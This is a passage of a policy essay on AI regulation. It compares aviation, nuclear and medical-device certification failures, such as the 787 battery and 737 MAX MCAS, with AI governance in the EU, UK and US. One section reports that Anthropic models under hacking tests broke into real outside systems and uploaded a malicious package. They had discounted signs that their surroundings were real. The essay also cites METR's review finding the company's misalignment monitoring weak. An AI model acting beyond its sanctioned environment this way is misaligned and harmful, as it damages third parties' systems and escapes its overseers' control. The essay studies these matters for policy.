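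The companies also had to judge how bad a failure would be. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery to create a short circuit. The cell released smoke. The neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire.

Boeing relied on this one nail test, which used an early version of the battery at the temperature of a typical flight, well below the permitted maximum of 158°F. The test battery also lacked the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. After the 2013 failures, American investigators repeated the nail test at the maximum temperature, and thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests and it spread in two, including one at 86°F, so a few more tests in 2006 might have exposed the hazard.

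There had also been a warning in the same month as the nail test, when a development battery burned at the company that made the charger. Investigators never established why, but they suspected that one cell had shorted internally and another had then been overcharged. GS Yuasa and Thales, the contractor responsible for the battery system, redesigned the battery to interrupt abnormal charging, which addressed the suspected overcharging but not the internal short.

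### What the special conditions achieved

The FAA and Boeing focused mainly on overcharging. The FAA, in explaining its conditions, described it as an especially likely cause of thermal runaway, and Boeing's safety assessment treated it as the only known way for the battery to catch fire. Boeing therefore designed the system to make overcharging extremely unlikely. The NTSB ruled out overcharging in the Boston fire and found that an internal short circuit had started thermal runaway in one cell, which then spread to the rest.

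The investigators blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not identifying the omission during certification. They also found defects in GS Yuasa's manufacturing that could cause short circuits. French investigators, who took part because Thales is a French company, objected that nobody had established what caused this one. The root cause did remain unknown, but that matters little for the certification failure, because Boeing knew that cells could short internally and misjudged the consequences.

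The FAA correctly classified the battery as novel, and its second special condition prohibited what happened in Boston. But a special condition can require a maker to prevent a hazard before anyone knows how to test for it. The documents that the FAA and Boeing agreed on did not connect each condition to the assumptions and tests meant to satisfy it. The FAA approved a test programme that never put a cell of the finished battery into thermal runaway, and its engineers and Boeing's reviewers missed the gap.

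People also carried over habits from the older technology. Boeing took the battery's maximum operating temperature from nickel-cadmium batteries, although the NTSB measured lithium-ion cells beginning to heat themselves at 144°F. The French investigators disputed this measurement, saying the heating was too slight for the equipment to detect reliably. The FAA office responsible for certifying the aircraft considered the battery redundant and therefore not critical, so the agency's system for choosing suppliers to inspect did not select GS Yuasa.

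The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, had asked the FAA to require a design that kept explosive or toxic gases out of the cabin. The agency replied that its conditions already limited such gases to harmless quantities, and made no change. After the failures, Boeing enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The union had not predicted the short circuit, but a sealed box and a duct protect the passengers whatever makes the battery fail. When regulators know a technology is new and have little data on it, they often do better to require that a failure be contained than to list its likely causes.

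The novelty finding was still useful, because under the old battery rules Boeing would have had fewer requirements to meet and the FAA would have had less reason to examine the battery at all. The FAA later treated non-rechargeable lithium batteries as novel too, writing special conditions for them on another version of the 787 (FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017)).

### Software the FAA did not recognise as novel

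The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the size and position of its engines led Boeing to add software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. In some conditions, the MAX's nose tended to pitch up as the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) increased. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

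A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019 because MCAS, the aircraft's flight control software, acted on false readings. The crashes killed 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had falsely indicated a stall in each case. The first safety issue on the FAA's (2021) list was the software's reliance on one sensor, and the second was its ability to reset and push the nose down again.

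The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how the MCAS software became much more powerful during development. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling standards. After flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, Boeing extended the software to low speeds. The maximum distance MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to cover the low-speed version.

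Boeing described MCAS in a way that made it hard to recognise as a new function. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring more certification and training work, according to minutes obtained by a US House of Representatives committee, which published its inquiry in September 2020. The staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had.

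The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same result in the certification papers, without relying on those minutes. Boeing had produced many of the papers by revising documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several files that went to different groups at the FAA. Some FAA staff knew about the software, but they would not have learned its inputs or the limits of its authority from the documents. Boeing's draft manual for pilots described MCAS, but the description was later removed. The FAA board that set training requirements was therefore not fully aware of the software.

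### How both tests missed it

The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative of the older 737. The guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the pilots as substantial.

The rule's focus on "the change and areas affected by the change" left a more serious gap. MCAS was a change, so Boeing had to assess it. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS acted on their readings, so a false reading that had been a nuisance on the older aircraft could now move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine areas *affecting* a change, which would have brought the sensors into the assessment.

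The MAX's new fly-by-wire spoilers were a more familiar kind of component. They are panels on the wings that respond to electrical signals instead of a mechanical link to the pilot's controls. The reviewers found that the spoilers appeared to meet all the flight standards checked in the review. This is modest evidence that the ordinary process can handle electronic controls when everyone knows what they are for, but it is not evidence about how well special conditions work.

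The reviewers thought MCAS should have qualified as novel under the test. Pilots and autopilots had long used the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, balancing it so that the pilot need not keep pushing or pulling. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the control column felt, and the standards had not been written with this use in mind. The reviewers thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have opened an issue paper, the document the agency uses to settle how a design will meet the rules. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces the pilot uses to raise or lower the nose.

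Boeing also had a precedent, because an earlier version of MCAS was already flying on a military tanker based on the 767. The reviewers thought the two versions differed enough that the FAA should have treated the MAX's as novel. The shared name made a new use look familiar, as it had when manufacturers moved surgical mesh from the abdomen to the pelvis.

### Safety analysis and delegation as rival explanations

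A critic could reasonably say that how MCAS was classified was a side issue, because Boeing's engineers should not have let one sensor control it regardless, and a competent safety analysis would have found the danger.

The analysis of MCAS was poor. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But a full low-speed activation of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds, and the software could then activate again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second assumption, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they were expecting.

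Boeing also made the required reliability easier to achieve. It classified one MCAS failure as hazardous, so the failure's probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the fault by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The fault itself could then be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not a standard way to meet the safety rule, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The adjustment is safe only if the fault is much less dangerous in other conditions, but both crashes began in ordinary flight within minutes of takeoff.

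Others blame delegation, in which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, as American law allows. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself. The reviewers saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. But they said delegation, which most aviation authorities use, need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

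The 787 case partly supports the critic, because the FAA identified the battery's novelty, wrote special conditions and reviewed the safety assessment, but still missed the hazard. The FAA might also have missed the hazard in MCAS even if it had written an issue paper. The reviewers were confident that FAA involvement would have improved the design partly because they already knew how the aircraft had crashed.

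The poor safety analysis was the more direct cause, and correcting it would have prevented the crashes however MCAS was classified. Classification still mattered because it influenced who checked the analysis. When the FAA knows a feature is novel, it writes an issue paper, assigns more of its own engineers and usually looks more closely at how pilots will react. MCAS got none of these. Boeing never identified it as needing assessment under the rule on how crews use equipment, and nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with it. The FAA also decided what to delegate without understanding what the software could do. The poor analysis and the classification are hard to separate as explanations because calling MCAS a small addition made it seem reasonable to let Boeing check its own work.

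### The 2020 reform and what has happened since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires makers of airliners to tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilots. It also lets the FAA help decide which company employees may act on its behalf, and restricts the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. These provisions address the right problem, since the FAA cannot classify a feature it does not know about, but they depend on the maker describing the system honestly and updating the description when the design changes.

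Reform of the changed product rule has been much slower. Section 117 of the act dealt with it, but the FAA did not set up a rulemaking advisory committee until April 2024. The committee delivered 14 recommendations that December, and the FAA asked for more detail in July 2025. The committee's reply, FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and consists mostly of proposed definitions and changes to guidance. In mid-August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old wording, including "areas affected by the change".

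The committee wants the FAA to publish a standard method for identifying affected areas, which applicants would repeat as the design develops. This could have helped with MCAS, whose scope grew during flight tests. But a method that only traces the effects of a change would still miss the angle-of-attack sensors MCAS relied on. Engineers also have to identify every existing part the new function depends on and ask what happens if that part malfunctions.

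In August 2024 the FAA issued a final rule updating its standard for system safety assessments, 22 years after an advisory committee submitted its proposals. Boeing had used draft guidance from the same effort for the 787. According to the NTSB, the draft advised manufacturers to be extra cautious wherever a safety conclusion depended on data or assumptions they could not fully justify. Boeing did not do this for the battery, and the FAA did not insist on it.

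## Whether existing frameworks can govern AI

Boeing's engineers specified what MCAS should do, so a reviewer with the right documents could have worked out how it would respond to a false sensor reading. Most current AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on large numbers of examples. A reviewer cannot tell by inspecting a finished network how it will respond to a new input.

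Safety regulators encounter AI both as components of products that agencies already regulate and as general-purpose models. A component does a particular job, such as marking tumours on a scan or driving a car, so an agency can ask its maker what it is for and test whether it does that. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and many companies build the same few models into their own products, so a developer cannot fully specify what its model is for.

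### AI components in reactors and aircraft

Nuclear regulators have concluded that their general principles still apply to AI, though much of the detail is missing. In a joint 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the American, British and Canadian regulators treated established safety engineering as the starting point. They advised designers to limit the damage an AI failure could do, because the AI's reliability is hard to quantify. The American regulator, the NRC, had already published a strategic plan that grades uses of AI by how much the AI decides, from advising an engineer to operating without one. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, called this plan the most significant guidance they knew of in the sector, but found that regulators had taken few concrete measures.

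Grading AI this way fits the NRC's approach to other digital equipment. If a plant uses a neural network to recommend when to service a pump, bad advice may cause the pump to fail, but the safety report probably already covers that failure. If the owner instead puts the network in the channels that trip the reactor, all of them may misread the same unfamiliar pressure pattern at once. The owner would have to show that this was sufficiently unlikely, but neural networks have almost no operating history in reactor protection, and engineers have not settled on a good process for developing them.

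Some uses of AI in the nuclear industry may never trigger the NRC's test under 10 CFR 50.59, which applies when an owner changes what the safety report describes. An engineer who drafts an analysis with a chatbot has not changed the plant. Verma and Williams describe generative AI in everyday nuclear work, including a chatbot that Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft, and worry about its effect on rigour and attention to detail. Quality rules still require someone to check the analysis, but a checker who expects human mistakes may miss a convincing fabrication by the chatbot. Verma and Williams want people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work, which would at least help the checker know what to look for.

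The FAA reached a similar judgement about aircraft. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), it proposed to work within its existing requirements and to proceed incrementally, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It also distinguished networks that the maker freezes before installation from those that keep learning in service. A type certificate approves a fixed design, which can include a frozen network. If the network kept learning, the aircraft would come to have a design the FAA had never examined.

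### A failure rate that nobody has agreed

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) contrast AI rules with aviation, where engineers work to a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. The EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary AI framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty set no figure for acceptable risk and provide no method for checking that a system meets one.

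The contrast makes aviation look slightly better than it is. To be 95% confident of a failure rate this low from flight experience alone, airlines would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a century. Software developers instead follow a standard called DO-178, under which they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The standard does not assign the software a failure rate. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed this way. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this record, because MCAS, the flight-control software involved, did what Boeing had specified. The record is therefore good evidence that such software meets its requirements, but it doesn't show whether those requirements are safe.

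Engineers lose this substitute for measurement when they use a neural network. If a braking system has to recognise pedestrians, no line of code in the network performs that task, so a reviewer can't trace the requirement to the code. Researchers have mathematically proved properties of small networks, including a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. But the computation required grows so quickly with network size that Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

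Under one proposal, a public authority would choose the acceptable failure probability and the operating conditions, and a statistical test would then estimate whether the system complies. The test makes small random changes to sample inputs and records how close the network comes to a wrong answer. On networks of about 300 neurons, for which researchers could calculate the exact result, the estimates were within 1% of it and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

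How much risk to accept is a political choice, so it is a good idea to separate it from testing whether a system meets the limit. But the test falls far short of aviation's standard of proof. It bounds its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.8/t² independent samples for 95% confidence that an estimate is within t of the true average. That means roughly 18,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point, and nearly two billion billion for one in a billion. The samples must also resemble the conditions of real use. The test deliberately excludes attackers, who would search for a change that makes the system fail.

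Until someone agrees on a figure and a way to check it, designers can limit the consequences of a failure, as the nuclear regulators advised and as Boeing did with the steel box around the 787 battery. For example, an ordinary program between the network and the controls can block any command outside a safe range. This suits a component with a known safe range, but nobody can write down such a range for a chatbot's answers.

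### The forklift and the AI Act

In 2026 the EU decided that machinery law, rather than the AI Act, should contain the AI requirements for machinery. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of many regulated products. These requirements apply directly to one group of products. For a second group, which includes aircraft, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the product's own law. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 27 July 2026 in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery into the second group. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the preamble's reason, that applying both laws together might lead to overlaps.

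Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of workers such as forklift drivers. They imagine a truck whose AI should brake when someone steps into its path but fails to recognise the person, and nobody can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into machinery law, and Ståhl and Romani say workers face uncertainty until then.

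Moving machinery out of the first group may have delayed protection for those workers by less than this suggests. The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The forklift's maker would therefore still have had two years to wait if machinery had stayed in the first group. The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements. The European standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that makers would follow to comply, and they published the first in October 2026.

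### The argument that existing law is enough

People who think that general-purpose AI needs no framework of its own can argue as follows:

1. AI does harm in particular uses, such as lending, hiring or diagnosis.
2. The regulators of those sectors can see those uses.
3. The legal duties in those sectors apply whatever tool a person uses.

Conclusion: AI needs no new framework.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best defence of the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They point out that a model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from the start of a fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and why. They therefore want the main defences against misuse placed closer to the harm, such as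 in the recipient's email filter. They also expect organisations to withhold important tasks from a system until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They still support some new policy, and want governments to collect much better evidence of how people use AI and how it fails.

British governments have relied on similar reasoning since 2023. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes how the regulators of data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety apply their existing laws to AI. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee in 2024, supported working through these regulators. But he wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers, Computer Weekly reported.

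It makes sense for existing regulators to govern AI because they oversee the uses in which many of its harms arise, much as the European drone categories regulate the flight. If software rejects a woman's job application because of her sex, the employer can be liable just as if a manager had done it. A central AI agency would have to learn employment law, banking and medicine before it could do this work as well as the regulators who do it now.

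### Harm before any regulated use

Four incidents at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, are hard to reconcile with the first premise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

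Breaking into computers is already a crime, but criminal liability usually depends on intent, and nobody at Anthropic intended this. The victims could perhaps sue for negligence, which might compensate them afterwards. Even if testing counts as a use of AI like any other, no bank or hospital regulator would have checked the network connection before the test, because the test was not part of banking or medicine.

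Older frameworks also regulate testing. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and an aircraft maker needs a special certificate for test flights. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA applied to experiments before there were products to sell. A rule for dangerous AI tests would be new for AI, but it would have plenty of precedent in other fields.

The incidents are better evidence of where harm can begin than of how bad it could get, since a correct network setting would have prevented them. But they do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will extend trust step by step. These models got access to other people's systems by accident, without anyone at Anthropic deciding that they were reliable enough to have it.

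A different problem arises when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can copy and run the model. Any injury will happen in a particular use, but by then the developer cannot take the model back. A regulator that waits for that use to act misses the only time, before release, when one decision could protect everybody.

### What a sector regulator can see

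Even when AI does harm in an ordinary use, the sector's regulator may not notice. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. It also found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work.

Coordination between regulators matters because the same model can be used in many sectors. Suppose ten regulators each expect five incidents a year involving the same model, and a faulty update raises this to nine. A regulator would see nine or more by chance in about 7% of years, so each might reasonably ignore the rise. Together they would have 90 incidents instead of the expected 50, which would almost never happen by chance. They could spot the fault only if each recorded which model was involved and someone added up the reports.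 This is an argument for a shared register, which a government could set up without replacing any sector's rules.

Regulators also need to see how a developer knows that its model is safe. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

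METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A financial regulator relying on the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. The review still shows that outsiders can check part of a safety claim without a new law, if the company lets them.

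Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, also depends on companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

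### Whom the existing duties reach

The third premise, that duties apply whatever the tool, is true of much of the law but leaves a gap, because most of these duties fall on the organisation that uses the AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to business users, which are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk.

A small recruitment firm might sort applications with a tool built on another company's model. Equality law applies to the firm, but the firm has not seen the training data and could not retrain the model. The developer could reduce bias for every customer at once, but its contract may say that customers use the model at their own risk. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, and would struggle to prove why it did. Equality law therefore puts little pressure on the developer,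 the company best placed to prevent the harm. The committee was examining human rights, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital that cannot inspect the model behind its scheduling software.

Duties also need somebody to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, recalled that early British laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used this history to argue for expert institutions as well as laws. The same problem arises whether AI is governed by a new statute or existing laws, because regulators without engineers would struggle to enforce either.

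Narayanan and Kapoor could concede most of these gaps and still oppose licences for AI models. A law could require developers to report incidents, admit evaluators and isolate dangerous tests, and otherwise leave banks and hospitals to their present regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those who want more regulation over how much harm a model could cause before, or outside, any ordinary use. Such a law may be enough if the harm is at most a few intrusions like Anthropic's, but if a single model could do catastrophic harm, a government would want the power to stop its release or its training.

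### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

Advocates of stronger rules often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is much harder to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for instance by showing which policies would fail. That is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a regulator who wants to borrow a rule has to ask, as Goodman would, whether the two technologies are alike in the respect that makes the rule work.

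Common-cause failure passes this test, because it comes from copying software and has little to do with reactors. If a bank and its auditor rely on the same model, the auditor may miss an error for the same reason the bank made it. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another has the same problem.

Learning from near misses should carry over to AI too, though less well. Airlines and nuclear plants have so few serious accidents that they study the events that nearly caused one. Nuclear companies also have a strong interest in each other's safety, which Verma and Williams illustrate with the industry saying "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". AI companies compete to release better models and may be less willing to share their near misses, so a government probably could not rely on voluntary reports.

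Approving a fixed design works poorly for general-purpose AI models. The FAA certifies an aircraft for stated conditions and can ground every aircraft of its type, as it did with US-registered Boeing 787s. An AI developer may replace a general-purpose model within months, and customers use it for purposes nobody listed. If the developer has published the weights, no order can take all the copies out of use. Target failure rates are also hard to apply, because engineers count failures against a specified function and a general-purpose model has no complete specification.

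Some researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in nuclear power and other industries use to persuade regulators that a design is safe. Verma and Williams found that the few attempts to write one for AI in safety-critical industries were narrow and concerned hypothetical systems. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, but a company can make a reasonable argument whose evidence is too weak to exclude the danger, as METR's review of Anthropic shows.

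### The United Kingdom

In the autumn of 2026, the British government left open whether AI needed new legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Business Quarter then quoted a government spokesperson who said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". The government announced no bill. A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

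In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed to explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government was already preparing, and related rules to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill and rules protect services such as hospitals and utilities. The risks covered by the proposal included autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Using this legislation could be quicker than passing a separate statute. But if the duties fall only on operators of essential services, a hospital whose systems an AI agent has broken into will have to report it, while the company that was testing the agent may not.

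The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November and listed ten gaps in the British framework. It found that the state has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and has no statutory power to get access to models. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or have their safety claims independently verified, and the controls on training, containment and internal use are inadequate. Developers also have no general duty to report incidents, the government cannot halt a deployment, and the safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The committee also found too little protection for whistleblowers and too few remedies for people who suffer harm.

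Most of these gaps arise before an AI system comes under a sector regulator, where the argument for relying on existing law is weakest. The committee thought Britain might need several measures to fill them rather than a single new framework: targeted legislation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, new criminal offences for misuse and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how old and new laws would work together.

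On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on the most advanced models and any legal duty to have them independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he did so because Britain might otherwise lose access to those models. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

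Reynolds's argument is about bargaining power, and it would hold even if existing rules were plainly inadequate. It deserves serious consideration because a law that ended AISI's early access to models could leave the government knowing less about them than it does now. But a company can easily threaten to withdraw, even though doing so would be expensive. The EU offers a partial test, because it has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its market is much larger than Britain's, so a developer might accept rules there and still refuse them in Britain.

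### The European Union and the United States

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, existing legislation gives some protection but "is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes. The final law therefore regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research.

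The EU AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like the EU's limit of 20 genetic changes in an edited plant, this threshold measures an amount rather than a hazard. A developer may find a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computation, and a model above the threshold may be harmless. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for technical standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following a standard would give developers a legal presumption of compliance, but following the code does not.

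The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time, and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Europeans still rely largely on older laws for the uses that the Act was first designed to control.

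*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

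The choice of trigger matters here, as it did for devices and crops. Approval before release would come too late to prevent accidents during testing, like Anthropic's. Evaluators inside the company might have asked whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and liability would have given the company another reason to check. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the evaluators would be examining models built after Congress wrote the law.

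## How often the judgement is wrong

Governing AI through existing regulators relies on them noticing when a product brings a hazard that their rules do not control. Their record in other fields should give some idea of how often they notice. The best data are on American medical devices, because the FDA publishes both its clearances and companies' recalls, but even these data do not provide the error rate a legislator would want to know.

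### Two errors, and failures that are neither

Missed novelty is the error of treating a technology as incremental when it brings a hazard that existing rules do not control, as happened with the flight control software on the 737 MAX. The opposite error, false novelty, is treating a technology as unprecedented when existing rules would have controlled its hazards. For example, the NRC's 1992 draft would have required prior review even for a digital pressure recorder that could go blank without causing harm.

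Either error can occur without anyone being at fault. Reviewers who missed a hazard may have had no way to learn of it, and the scientists who asked for controls on recombinant DNA could not yet estimate the risk.

Products also injure people when nobody has made either error. Poly Implant Prothèse put industrial-grade silicone in its breast implants. Comparing the approved design with older implants would not have revealed this. *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels* lists the scandal among the likely reasons for Europe's stricter device law of 2017. Reviewers may also rightly accept a known risk of one failure in 10,000, and the failure may happen in the first month. With the Boeing 787's battery, the FAA correctly judged that the technology was new but approved inadequate tests.

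An agency can also make the wrong judgement without anyone getting hurt, as at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant, so accident counts miss some errors. Counting every error requires examining each product to see whether it brought a new hazard and whether a rule already controlled it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them for products that bring a new hazard. Reviewers catch 70% of those 50 and wrongly flag 10% of the other 950.

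| | New hazard | No new hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as new | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Passed as familiar | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 products that reviewers flagged, only 35 (27%) are truly new, so a critic could call the agency obstructive for giving the rest extra attention they did not need. Of the 870 products that reviewers passed as familiar, 15 (1.7%) are new. That error rate looks low, but those 15 are 30% of the 50 products with new hazards.

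These percentages depend heavily on the base rate, the share of applications that bring a new hazard. If 200 of the 1,000 applications do, equally skilled reviewers will miss 60 of them, and 7.7% of the products they pass will have a new hazard. About 64% of their flags will be correct. An agency's good record with a mature technology is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a young one, even if its staff are just as capable.

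A real agency knows only the row totals, 130 and 870. It may later learn of some of the 15 missed products from injury reports, but it has no comparable way to learn of the 95 false alarms.

### Recalls of devices cleared by comparison

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that violates the law FDA enforces. FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious. They involve products that could well cause serious injury or death. In a Class II recall, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely.

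Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices that FDA cleared through the 510(k) route from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had issued Class I or II recalls for 4,007 of them (11.4%). *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives the same percentage for 45,182 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, excluding those for plastic surgery.

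A device whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled itself than one whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). That increase is 81% of the average recall rate. But only about 280 devices (0.8%) had such predicates, so even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

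*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 devices from the same route that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Later devices with a Class I recall among their predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves.

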